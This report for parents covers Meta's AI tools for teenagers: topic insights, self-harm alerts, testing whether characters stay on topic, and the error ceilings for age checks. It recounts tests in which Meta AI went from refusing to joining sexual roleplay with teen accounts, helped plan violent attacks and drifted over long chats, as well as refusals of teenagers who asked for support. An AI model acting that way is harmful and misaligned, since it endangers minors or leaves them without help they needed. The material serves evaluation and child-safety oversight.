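| Label the parent sees | An ordinary question | A question the parent might want to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | How can I help a friend whose siblings ignore him? | Do you like talking to me as much as I like talking to you? |
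| Writing | How should I structure my history essay? | Can you help me write a love letter to someone I met online? |
| Health and Well-being | How should I stretch before a run? | How do I know if I'm drinking too much? |
| Lifestyle | What's an easy snack after school? | What should I drink at a party to get drunk quickly? |
| Technology | How do I code a website? | How do I hide an app on my phone? |

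When a parent taps a topic, Meta lists every subject the topic could include, without showing which ones the teenager raised. A parent who opens "Health and Well-being" after their child asks about running will also see substance use and recovery on the list. Some parents will wrongly conclude that their child asked about drugs. Meta warns that a listed topic doesn't mean the teenager asked about everything under it, but the warning is on a help page that many parents won't open.

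Meta also doesn't mention a message count. Going by its description, a single question about a friend and two hours of nightly conversation about loneliness would each produce one label. The time reports give parents some idea of the amount, but they cover the whole app.

Showing parents less detail has advantages. Teenagers may have good reasons to ask about sexuality, faith or trouble at home without their parents reading the question, and some would be in danger if a parent did. A teenager who expected a parent to read every message might also move to another company's chatbot, where the parent would see nothing. Meta could still tell parents more without revealing any message, by showing only the subjects that came up or by giving "interactions with AI" its own label.

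For now, parents can best use the list to start a conversation, for example by asking about a label that is new or appears every week. Neither a label like that nor an ordinary-looking list reliably shows whether something is wrong.

### Asking the teenager

Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on 11 questions for parents to ask, each with advice on how to approach it. The questions are on the Family Center website, and the Insights tab links to them.

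In one of the questions, a parent who has seen a topic on the list mentions it and asks what has been on the teenager's mind in that area. Meta suggests looking at the list together instead of checking it alone, so that the teenager doesn't feel the parent is trying to catch them out. The teenager can see the topics too, so the parent gains little by checking in secret.

Other questions cover things the list can't show. One is whether the teenager has ever asked an AI something because it "felt easier than asking a real person". This helps with the problem of the "Relationships" label, because it lets the teenager talk about relying on the assistant without being accused of it. Another is whether they would tell the parent if an AI made them uncomfortable. The advice is to promise not to overreact, and to drop the subject if the teenager brushes it off.

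The set also covers AI mistakes, rules about schoolwork, and what the teenager would never tell a chatbot. The guidance on that last subject includes a reminder to parents that a conversation with a bot can feel private even though the messages are still data stored somewhere.

The final question is probably the most useful. The parent admits to knowing little about how the teenager uses AI and asks for a demonstration. In ten minutes a parent could learn which apps the teenager uses, how they talk to the assistant and whether they use chatbots from other companies, none of which appears in the topic list. But the teenager has to be willing, and one with something to hide can choose what to show.

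If a teenager refuses to link accounts for supervision, parents can still ask all of these questions except the one about topics.

### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

If a teenager told Meta AI that they wanted to hurt themselves, the topic list would probably show "Health and Well-being", the same label as for a question about exercise. In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for conversations about self-harm.

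Meta was already alerting parents about searches before it introduced alerts based on what teenagers write to Meta AI. Ortutay, in *Instagram says it will notify parents*, reported that Instagram would notify supervising parents if a teenager repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. Those alerts require several searches within a short time, but Meta doesn't describe any need for repetition in the newer ones.

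Meta built software to look for conversations in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, even a subtle one. A person then reviews each conversation the software flags. If the reviewer thinks the teenager may be at risk, or can't tell what the teenager meant, Meta alerts the supervising parent.

*Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNET report that parents get a notification with expert advice on raising the subject, but not the teenager's exact message. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes links to support resources in the alert. Meta's announcement doesn't mention telling the teenager about the alert, so the parent should be ready for the teenager to be surprised.

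At launch, the alerts went to parents using Instagram supervision in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, but not in Brazil, which had been among the first countries to get topic insights. Meta planned to extend them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026. In late October, WXYZ's *Interactive* (2026) described alerts that covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, after Meta added Facebook searches to them.

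Meta tied the chat alerts to Instagram supervision, so a parent who has linked only the Meta AI app may not receive them. If the teenager has an Instagram account, linking it as well is safer. Parents should also turn on push notifications for Family Center, because an alert loses most of its value if it goes unread for several days.

### False alerts and missed ones

Meta wrote that it would "err on the side of caution" when a teenager's intent was ambiguous, and that parents would sometimes receive alerts without real cause for concern. The teenager might be writing a story, quoting a song or worrying about a friend.

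As an invented example, suppose 10,000 supervised teenagers use Meta AI in a month and 50 of them are at real risk. If the software catches 90% of those at risk, it flags 45. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950, that adds about 100 more. Suppose reviewers dismiss half of these mistaken flags and let the rest through as ambiguous. Meta would then send about 95 alerts, of which 45 would be correct.

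Even with fairly accurate software, about half the alerts in this example would be false, because so few of the teenagers are at risk. Meta gave no error rates when it announced the alerts, and the real proportion of false ones could be much lower or higher. A parent who gets an alert should take it seriously without treating it as a diagnosis.

A false alert may badly frighten a parent, who can't check whether the message was a song lyric because the alert doesn't include it. The teenager may feel spied on and stop confiding in anyone. If a parent is violent or is the cause of the distress, an alert could put the teenager in danger, and Meta's announcement doesn't describe any exception for such cases.

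A missed alert could lead to a death, though, so Meta is probably right to lean towards sending too many. Meta supported this approach by quoting Magid, whose nonprofit it has funded. He said that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if a child may be at risk. His argument is reasonable, but it would weaken if false alerts were so common that parents began to ignore them.

Human review helps only with false alarms, because reviewers see only the conversations that the software has flagged. They can't find the five at-risk teenagers whom the software misses in the example. Review can also delay an alert, and Meta didn't say how soon a reviewer would look at a flagged chat.

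Some evidence suggests that Meta's systems have missed clear warnings before. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested Meta AI and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The group reported in its assessment, *Meta AI*, that safety systems "regularly fail when teens are in crisis" and overlook clear signs of self-harm and suicide risk. It also found that Meta AI often refused teenagers who asked for healthy support.

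Those tests date from August 2025, almost a year before the alerts, and covered the assistant's behaviour, so they don't measure the new detection software. They do show that Meta had trouble recognising teenagers in distress quite recently. Meta has since asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review the assistant's responses to hundreds of prompts. It is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. Common Sense Media had criticised similar failings.

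The absence of an alert doesn't mean a teenager is safe. The teenager may have used WhatsApp or another company's chatbot, or may not have mentioned the problem to any chatbot. A parent who is already worried should ask the teenager directly and contact a doctor or a crisis line, whatever Family Center shows.

In July Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Extending this to chats would also help teenagers who have no supervising parent to receive alerts.

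## Checking that a character keeps to school, sports and hobbies

Parents won't be able to read their teenagers' chats with Meta's new characters, so they will have to rely largely on outside tests to learn whether the characters keep to education, sport and hobbies. Nobody can run those tests on a teenager's account until Meta brings the characters back, but earlier tests of its chatbots help show how to design the new tests.

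### Four ways to hold a chatbot to a subject

The simplest way to keep characters to these topics is to choose which ones teenagers can open. Meta might approve a football coach and a chess tutor and leave out the rest. But this only controls how a character is presented. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025) noted that Meta's user-made characters ran on the same technology as its assistant. A football coach built that way can discuss anything the assistant can, unless something else prevents it.

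A company can also give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, which the software adds before the conversation begins. For the coach, the company might tell the model to discuss only football and fitness and to steer other questions back to those topics. Staff can rewrite these instructions in minutes, but models don't always follow them.

To train a model on refusals, the company collects sample questions and the answers it wants, including polite refusals, and adjusts the model itself until it responds to new questions in a similar way. The trained model may still answer a forbidden question that is unlike the samples, or refuse a harmless one that resembles a sample it was trained to refuse.

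The remaining method uses classifiers, separate programs that sort messages into categories. One can check what the teenager writes before the model receives it, and another can check the model's reply before the teenager sees it. If a message falls into a forbidden category, the app shows a standard refusal. Classifiers still work when the model fails to follow its instructions, but one that checks messages one at a time can miss a problem that builds up over a conversation.

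Meta has disclosed some of what it does, mostly in general terms.

| Method | What Meta has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Approved characters | Teenagers had a "limited group" in October 2025, but Meta did not list them in its announcement |
| Written instructions | A guide for parents mentioned "guidelines that tell a generative AI model what it can and cannot produce", which could also describe training |
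| Training on refusals | Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots to avoid four sensitive subjects with teenagers, and its help page says Meta AI "has been trained to respond safely to teens" |
| Classifiers | Software looks for signs of suicide and self-harm in chats with Meta AI so that Meta can alert parents; Meta has not described any that keep characters to a subject |

After testing Meta's chatbots, Common Sense Media urged the company to replace "keyword-based filtering", so Meta probably had some kind of filter in 2025. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers combines settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group within Common Sense Media.

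Meta also hasn't said whether each character must keep to its own subject or may discuss anything on the approved list. If the football coach helped a teenager with an essay on the French Revolution, it would break the narrower rule but not the broader one. The broader rule seems more sensible, since helping with an essay is harmless, but testers need to know which rule Meta means before they can count failures.

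Meta has a good reason not to publish its exact instructions, because doing so could help people get around them. It could still publish the list of approved characters, the subjects each may discuss, and how often the characters stray from those subjects in its own tests.

### The 13+ setting and film ratings

The 13+ setting limits how mature a chatbot's replies can be, alongside a separate limit on subjects. A character could discuss an approved subject such as skateboarding and still break the 13+ standard by encouraging a dangerous trick. Meta's help page lists risky stunts and profanity among the topics with stricter guidelines for teenagers.

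Meta first compared the standard to PG-13, the US film rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The Motion Picture Association objected to this use of the rating. Meta changed its wording in April and May 2026, after the two reached an agreement. It now describes the standard as "inspired by" ratings for ages 13 and over. It also says that its moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board" and that the experience may differ.

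The amended text is hard to use as a test. In the October post, Mosseri and Wang now give the goal as avoiding "age-inappropriate responses that would feel out of place in an age-appropriate movie", which is close to circular. Meta's announcement of topic insights is slightly clearer because it refers to a "13+ movie". Both describe a goal, so one bad reply wouldn't prove that Meta had broken a promise.

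The association had a point, though it also had a commercial interest in the name. Film raters watch a finished film before its release, and every viewer then sees the same film. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so nobody can approve its replies in advance. The closest substitute is to test a large sample of replies and publish the failure rate.

### Staying on the subject while flirting

Film ratings also have no criteria for how a chatbot treats its user, because films don't talk to their viewers. A limit on subjects wouldn't catch a football coach character that kept to football but told a lonely 14-year-old that it thought about them all day, flirted with them, or suggested that nobody else believed in them.

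Meta's chatbots have already made flirtatious or romantic conversation in settings that involve the approved subjects. Common Sense Media found that one of Meta's characters told a teenage test account, "Oh yeah I saw you in the hallway. You're like really pretty." A program that checks only the subject could reasonably classify that as school. In one of The Wall Street Journal's tests, Meta AI played a track coach in a romantic relationship with a middle-school pupil, a scenario that involves both school and sports.

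OpenAI has written rules for this kind of behaviour, which give testers something definite to check. With users under 18, ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for them, imply that it has a body or claim to be conscious. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person.

When Meta described its characters in October, it ruled out romance but did not mention flattery or emotional dependence. The rules should allow some warmth, since good coaches encourage people, but they could forbid characters from claiming to be human, saying they miss the user or discouraging the user from seeing friends.

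### What testers found on teenagers' accounts

Starting in January 2025, The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters over several months. Some used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta AI took part in sexual roleplay on those accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused or changed the subject at first, but regularly went along with the roleplay later.

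Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman described the scenarios as "so manufactured" that they were hypothetical. The Wall Street Journal did not publish a failure rate, so its report can't show how often an ordinary teenager would have met such replies. But the failures seem much easier to produce than Meta suggested. The spokesman spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products", whereas a Meta employee had written internally that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who claimed to be 13.

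Meta nevertheless changed the assistant after seeing the results. It made a separate version for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing, and restricted explicit audio in celebrities' voices. In the days before publication, the newspaper found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual roleplay with users who said they were underage. The new protection seems to have depended on the birthday on the account, so testers have to record both the registered age and any age they mention in the chat.

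Common Sense Media published its assessment on 28 August 2025. Its testers used accounts with teenage ages on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Meta AI, and talked to both the assistant and the characters. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney, who runs the organisation's AI testing, told a US Senate committee that it had worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford on its chatbot tests.

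According to the assessment, Meta's spring changes greatly improved the filtering of sexual content on teenage accounts, though explicit roleplay sometimes got through. Meta AI also failed to recognise a description of a teacher grooming a pupil, which contained none of the explicit language that usually set off its filters. In other chats, characters took part in detailed roleplay about drugs, and occasionally started it.

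Like the newspaper's report, the published assessment gives examples but not the number of conversations the testers held. It is therefore good evidence that several kinds of failure existed, but weak evidence of how common they were. Meta announced its interim training changes and its smaller selection of characters the next day. It was also under pressure from Reuters' reporting and senators, so the assessment may not have been the main cause.

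A later test produced a percentage only for the assistant. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harm, and CNN asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that the researchers used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. They ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, and Better Internet for Kids (2026) places the accounts in the US and Ireland.

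Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses. Only Perplexity did worse, at 100%. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, so a general-purpose chatbot can do much better. The researchers chose requests that a chatbot should refuse, so the 97% applies to those requests and not to Meta AI's chats with teenagers in general. Still, Meta had begun introducing the 13+ standard in the US in October, and its assistant was failing on a subject far more serious than swearing.

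NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor at the university, gave expert evidence for New Mexico in its case against Meta. He cited internal Meta tests in which the company's chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time. This maximum may describe a product teenagers never used, because Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on tests of a product Meta had not released. If Meta held the product back because of such results, the testing worked as intended.

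Meta can also test on a large scale. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* described a project in which hundreds of contractors used fake under-18 accounts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. Meta defended such testing as "responsible, industry-standard practice". It would struggle to argue that outsiders shouldn't test its own characters this way, or that it lacks the resources to publish comparable results for them.

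### Longer conversations and better benchmarks

A character that keeps to football for five minutes may stray from it over an hour. The model writes each reply using the conversation so far, and as the conversation grows, the original instructions make up a smaller part of the text. The model's earlier replies also influence the next one. If a coach character has become slightly more affectionate with each message, another affectionate message fits the pattern.

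Longer chats would carry more risk even if the model didn't drift. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, whatever came before. A chat with 10 replies then has about a 1% chance of at least one breach, and a chat with 100 replies about 9.5%. Teenagers who use a character for company are likely to have the longest chats, so they would face more of this risk than those who ask a quick homework question.

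In a Common Sense Media announcement about ChatGPT, Torney warned that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations". Later tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts suggest that safety systems may miss a problem even in a long conversation. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) described testers who posed as teenagers and discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Even the hour-long chats triggered no alert to the linked parent.

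The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive chats behind them. It concluded that the alerts probably depended more on the account's history than on how serious a message was. The institute tested another company's alerts, so its results don't show how well Meta's characters will keep to a subject. They are still a reason to test the characters on both new accounts and accounts with some history.

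The same assessment offers a good model for measuring change. Testers ran a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers on 18 August. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total. Refusals of explicit sexual roleplay held up, but some other protections got worse, which testing only after the launch would have missed.

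Many researchers instead use benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that let them compare models quickly. They usually send the prompts straight to the underlying model through a programming interface. Torney explained in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that this can leave out the system prompt, classifiers, memory and parental settings that shape what a teenager sees. A benchmark score for the model behind Meta's characters could therefore make them look safer or less safe than they are. It could show which model is the better starting point, but not whether a coach character on a 13-year-old's Instagram account keeps to football.

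Companies can also improve a benchmark score without fixing the underlying problem, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* points out. The institute gets some of its funding from industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it has full control over its findings. It prefers to have adults hold conversations on accounts set to particular ages. This is slower but better for checking Meta's promise, which concerns a product rather than a model.

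### How to test a relaunched character

Testers should define a breach before they start, or they may adjust the definition to fit what they find. They should grade subject, tone and refusals separately, because a reply can pass on one and fail on another. The table shows these grades for invented replies from a football coach character.

| What the teenager writes | What the coach replies | About football? | Grade |
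|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get faster before trials? | Try two short sprint sessions a week, with a rest day after each. | Yes | Acceptable |
| I scored today! | I knew you would. I've missed you all day. | Yes | Breach of tone |
| Can you write my history essay? | Here's a full essay on the French Revolution. | No | Depends on how Meta defines the limit |
| I've stopped eating so I'll be lighter for trials. | Let's get back to your passing. | Yes | Wrong refusal |
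| I've stopped eating so I'll be lighter for trials. | That could make you ill. Please tell a parent or doctor today. | No | Acceptable |

The accounts should cover the age range, for example with registered ages of 13, 15 and 17. Testers also need to confirm that each account has the teenage protections on, since companies often introduce them gradually. An adult account given the same prompts is a useful comparison. If the coach behaves the same way on the teenage and adult accounts, the protections may not be working, or Meta may have applied them to everyone.

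Most of the conversations should resemble what teenagers write, including short messages, slang and changes of subject. A smaller set can test what happens when a user keeps pushing for something the character should refuse. Testers should report the two sets separately, so that readers can see how often a typical teenager would encounter a breach as well as how well the limits work when a user persists. This would address Meta's complaint about the newspaper's tests.

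Testers should run each prompt more than once, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. They also need conversations of different lengths. Testing three ages and three lengths, with 300 conversations for each combination, would take 2,700 conversations. If the lengths are 5, 20 and 60 minutes, that comes to 1,275 hours, or about four weeks' work for eight people, which a nonprofit could manage but not every week.

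People should grade the replies without knowing which account or version of the character produced them. Two people should grade each conversation, and a third should settle disagreements. The published results should include how often the first two agreed. Software can help sort thousands of replies, but it may miss the same things as the chatbot it is checking. Specialists in child development would be especially useful for grading tone, because a friendly remark and a manipulative one can look alike.

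Testers must then repeat the work after each major update. Torney acknowledged that a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed by the time the assessment is published. Running a smaller set of the same prompts every month would give earlier warning.

An old result isn't enough. A parent who relied in 2025 on how Meta's chatbot had performed in 2023 would have been badly misled. At a hacking conference in 2023, the chatbot was much less likely to misbehave than its rivals, The Wall Street Journal reported. People familiar with what followed told the newspaper that Zuckerberg thought the team was being too cautious, and Meta loosened the rules to allow explicit content in romantic roleplay. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

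Testing with fake accounts also has legal and ethical problems. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI all prohibit the kind of testing Meta's contractors did, and outside researchers should take legal advice before using invented birthdays on Meta's apps. Meta could remove most of the difficulty by giving approved researchers test accounts, as long as it treated them like real ones. Adults should run all the conversations, because a test meant to find harmful replies shouldn't expose a child to them.

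### What 300 clean conversations would prove

Even if testers find no breach in 300 independent conversations with the coach, the real breach rate could be above zero. If the chance of a breach in each conversation is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. At a breach rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

If 1% or more of conversations contained a breach, testers would be unlikely to find none in 300. Finding none would therefore let them say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations quickly gives the same answer. In a million chats, a rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 with a breach.

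| Conversations without a breach | Upper limit on the breach rate, with 95% confidence | Breaches this would allow in a million chats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, so the real number could be far lower. But small tests easily miss rare failures. If the coach broke the rules in one chat out of 1,000, testers who held 300 chats would have a 74% chance of seeing no violations.

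The upper limit applies only to the kind of conversation tested. If the 300 conversations are split equally between accounts for 13-, 15- and 17-year-olds, finding no failures in the 100 conversations for 13-year-olds still allows a failure rate of up to 3% at that age. Testing five-minute chats also gives little information about the failure rate in hour-long ones.

The conversations also have to be independent. A single chat with 300 replies counts as one conversation, because each reply depends on those before it. Several chats on one account may not be independent, since Common Sense Media found that Meta AI stored details from chats and brought them up again. Testers can avoid this by using a new account for each conversation, and can check the effect of memory with a separate group of older accounts.

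Graders' mistakes weaken the result further. If graders miss one breach in five, finding none in a set of 300 means the breach rate is below about 1.2% instead of 1%. A single confirmed breach in 300 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

Parents can still learn something by asking a character a few questions with their teenager. One clear breach shows that the character isn't safe to use unsupervised. But ten answers that stay within the limits are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, so they don't prove that the limits work.

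### Refusing a teenager who needs help

A character could get a perfect score on a test for topic breaches by refusing to talk about anything difficult, but that would be a serious failure too. Because the conversation began with football, a teenager might tell a coach character about an injury, an eating problem or an adult at the club who touches them. If the character steers them back to passing drills, they could learn not to mention it again.

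In Common Sense Media's tests, Meta AI refused some requests for support, including questions about friendships and growing up, sometimes with little more than "Sorry, I can't help". Stricter filters overall would probably have prevented some of the harmful replies but also caused more refusals.

Meta's published rules don't make clear how far its AI may discuss sensitive subjects with teenagers. The October rule bars characters from "age-inappropriate discussions" of suicide and similar subjects, which leaves room for a supportive reply. The rule for the assistant is stricter. According to Meta's help page, it is designed to suggest outside resources on mental health "rather than have a chat". The clinicians' review that Meta described in July aims for warmer replies, so the company may be moving away from abrupt refusals.

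A character with a narrow subject should probably give a short reply that takes the teenager seriously, then suggest contacting a trusted adult or a suitable service. A coach character should be able to explain that a head injury needs a doctor, but it doesn't need to answer every medical question and shouldn't try to be a therapist. Meta can be strict about refusing romance because a teenager loses very little by it, but it should accept more departures from the subject where health or safety is involved.

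Testers can use a separate set of conversations to measure how often a character fails to help when it should. The Youth AI Safety Institute currently requires a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. If 2,000 of a hypothetical million chats contained such a disclosure, a character that just met that standard would miss 100, and one that failed a quarter of the time would miss 500. In the institute's October tests, ChatGPT's teenage version missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made.

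Checking the 95% standard takes fewer conversations than looking for rare breaches. If a character responds properly to 59 independent disclosures in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it will respond properly to more than 95% of similar disclosures. The test should include indirect disclosures, such as a teenager writing that the team would be better off without them.

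## Working out which users are teenagers

Meta's protections for teenagers apply only to accounts it identifies as belonging to teenagers. If a 15-year-old gives an adult birthday and Meta doesn't notice, the account keeps its access to AI characters during the pause and gets the adult version of Meta AI. When the new characters arrive, their topic limits won't apply to that account either. A parent can't set up supervision until the age on the account is corrected, because supervision is available only for teenagers' accounts.

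### Five ways to estimate an age

Meta starts with the birthday a user enters when signing up, which a child can make up. If someone later tries to change a birthday from under 18 to over 18, Meta asks for an identity document or a face scan, but a teenager who entered an adult's birthday when signing up never triggers that check.

Age prediction is supposed to find those teenagers. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, Ortutay (2026) listed the clues Instagram uses, including posts about school or birthdays, the posts a user likes or lingers on, their friends, and the times they log in. If the software classifies an account with an adult birthday as probably a teenager's, Meta turns it into a Teen Account.

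These clues are indirect, and a new account has very few of them. A teenager who only watches videos and follows older people may look like an adult, and a teacher who posts about school every day may look like a pupil.

Meta has also introduced the software gradually. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), the company first used it to move suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts on Instagram in the US, Australia, Canada and the UK. The EU and Brazil followed in May 2026, when Meta also started using it on Facebook in the US. *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* (Hussain, 2026) reported that Meta began expanding it on Instagram to the rest of the world in November, with similar software due on Threads by the end of the year. Although Meta called the January pause global, in many countries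 it may therefore at first have covered only teenagers who had given their real age.

In a face-based age check, the user records a video selfie, and software from a company such as Yoti estimates their age. This works well for people far from the age limit and poorly for those close to it. The safety chief of Roblox, a gaming platform that uses such scans, said they were accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. A one-year error can classify a 17-year-old as an adult. Dawn's *Australian report raises concerns over age-verification software ahead of teen social ban* described a government trial that found worse results near the age of 16, particularly for teenage girls and people who weren't white.

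An identity document gives an actual date of birth, so it is the best evidence of the five if it belongs to the person using the account, but a teenager could borrow an older sibling's document. Some adults have no suitable document, and many who do would rather not send it to Meta.

App stores can also supply a user's age range. A parent sets up the teenager's device, the store assigns an age range, and Apple passes that range to the developer when the teenager downloads an app. Meta has begun using this signal in Australia. The signal fails if the parent enters the wrong age or lets the teenager use a device registered to an adult.

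### The error ceilings in the consent judgment

In August 2026 Meta and the attorneys general of most US states agreed to a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. PPC Land (2026) reported that a federal judge signed it on 26 August and that it took effect the next day. Meta has a year from that date to apply at least one age-checking method to every Facebook and Instagram user in those states.

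The judgment limits the "U18 False Positive Rate", the share of 13- to 17-year-olds whom a method wrongly classes as adults. The limits depend on the teenager's age and on who developed the method, according to clauses reproduced by the digital rights group EFF (2026). The table applies these limits to 100,000 teenagers in each age group.

| Method and deadline | Ceiling, ages 16–17 | Treated as adults, out of 100,000 | Ceiling, ages 13–15 | Treated as adults, out of 100,000 |
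|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, by late August 2027 | 10% | 10,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| Meta's own, by late August 2027 | 14% | 14,000 | 7% | 7,000 |
| Meta's own, by late August 2028 | 10% | 10,000 | 5% | 5,000 |

Meta could treat 21,000 of these 200,000 teenagers as adults and still comply with the first-year ceilings for its own methods. A year later, it could treat 15,000 as adults. EFF's summary gives 3% as the final ceiling for younger teenagers under every method, but the clause it quotes allows 5% for Meta's own methods.

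If Meta builds or buys a face scanner that works the same way as one on the market, the stricter figures apply, not the looser ceiling.

The higher limits on error rates for 16- and 17-year-olds make technical sense, since this group is harder to tell from adults. But a 7% error rate for 13- to 15-year-olds is hard to accept for romantic chatbots, because it would give thousands of these children adult access.

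### What the error rate leaves out

The count excludes "method circumvention", which presumably means tricks such as showing someone else's identity document. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 older teenagers get through this way and Meta leaves them out of the calculation. Meta could then misclassify 14% of the other 95,000, or 13,300. That would put 18,300 teenagers on adult accounts, although the official rate would still be 14%.

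New York's rules are stricter, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They count inconclusive checks as false positives and also require platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy. Utah passed a law requiring 95% overall accuracy, but a court has blocked it while considering a legal challenge.

The judgment does address circumvention in other ways. Meta must limit how many times a user can attempt an age check and watch for behaviour suggesting that a teenager has passed one by deception. If it finds such behaviour, it must require another check or treat the user as a teenager.

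The limit on attempts matters because each retry gives the check another chance to be wrong. If a face scan has a 10% chance of passing a 17-year-old as an adult, three independent attempts would give a 27% chance of at least one pass, though the real figure would probably be lower because scans of the same face aren't fully independent. Repeated attempts have already been a problem in Australia, which since December 2025 has required large social platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. According to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, some platforms let children repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over.

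The result also depends on which teenagers Meta includes in its tests. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 teenagers gave their real birthday and 20,000 claimed to be adults. If age prediction finds only half of those who lied, it misses 10,000. The error rate is then 10% if the tests include all 100,000 teenagers, but 50% if they include only the 20,000 the software is meant to find. To interpret Meta's results, readers need to know whether the sample includes teenagers who gave their real birthday.

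### Whether the ceilings reach Meta's other AI products

The duty to check ages covers users of Facebook and Instagram, but not of WhatsApp, Threads or the separate Meta AI app. The checks should also help with Meta AI and any AI characters inside Facebook and Instagram, because Meta decides what to offer an account partly by the user's age.

Meta could carry an age classification from Instagram over to a linked Meta AI account, which would be sensible. But the limits would not cover a teenager who signs up for the Meta AI app without linking it to Facebook or Instagram. Parents should check the birthday on that account themselves, especially because the app is designed for talking to a chatbot.

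Once the system is in place, Meta must treat a new Facebook or Instagram user as a teenager if it hasn't assessed their age after 14 days. Users who claim to be adults are an exception, and get a separately defined set of protections. EFF's summary leaves out this exception, though it appears in the clause EFF quotes.

### Adults in teenage settings

Age checks can also misclassify an adult as a teenager. That adult loses access to AI characters during the pause and, under the judgment, would also face time limits meant for children. EFF points out that the judgment sets no limit on this error.

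Age prediction can miss teenagers or mistake adults for them, and reducing one error usually increases the other. It can be thought of as giving each account a score for how likely its user is to be a teenager, with Meta choosing the score at which protections switch on. A lower cut-off catches more teenagers but also more adults who resemble them.

In an invented example, the software checks 100,000 older teenagers and a million adults. At one cut-off, it misses 14% of the teenagers and wrongly restricts 2% of the adults, so 14,000 teenagers get adult accounts and 20,000 adults get teenage ones. At a lower cut-off, it misses 10% of the teenagers but restricts 4% of the adults. The lower cut-off therefore protects another 4,000 teenagers but wrongly restricts another 20,000 adults.

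Since the judgment limits only the number of missed teenagers, Meta could meet that limit by lowering the cut-off. It has a commercial reason not to lower it too far, because adults who run into restrictions may use its apps less. The judgment also requires a clear way to appeal, a timely decision and an explanation. But an adult may have to provide a face scan or identity document to win the appeal, and face scans are least reliable for people who have just turned 18.

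Better software could reduce both errors at once, but it usually requires more information about each user, which is the main source of the privacy dispute.

### How accurate Meta's age prediction is

Meta published no accuracy figures when it expanded age prediction in May 2026, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) pointed out. It said only that the software had put "millions of accounts" under teenage protections. In November, Meta called the results encouraging. The number of accounts moved doesn't show how many teenagers the software missed or how many of those accounts belonged to adults.

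Biometric Update's *Facebook introduces Yoti age estimation in Australia ahead of global rollout* reported Meta's claim that its checks stopped 96% of teenagers who tried to misrepresent their age by changing it. The figure covers only teenagers Meta already had on record as under 18, so it doesn't apply to those who lied about their age when they signed up.

The best outside evidence comes from Australia, though the age limit there is 16 and the results don't directly measure the software's accuracy. Before the law took effect, Meta warned of a "significant" margin of error around that age, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Warns of Compliance Errors as Australian Under-16 Ban Nears* (2025). The company expected to miss some children and remove some people who were old enough.

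In January and February 2026, eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Among those whose child had an Instagram account before the ban, 69.1% said the child still had one. For Facebook the figure was 63.6%. Across all platforms, the most common reason parents gave for a child keeping an account was that the platform hadn't yet asked for proof of age.

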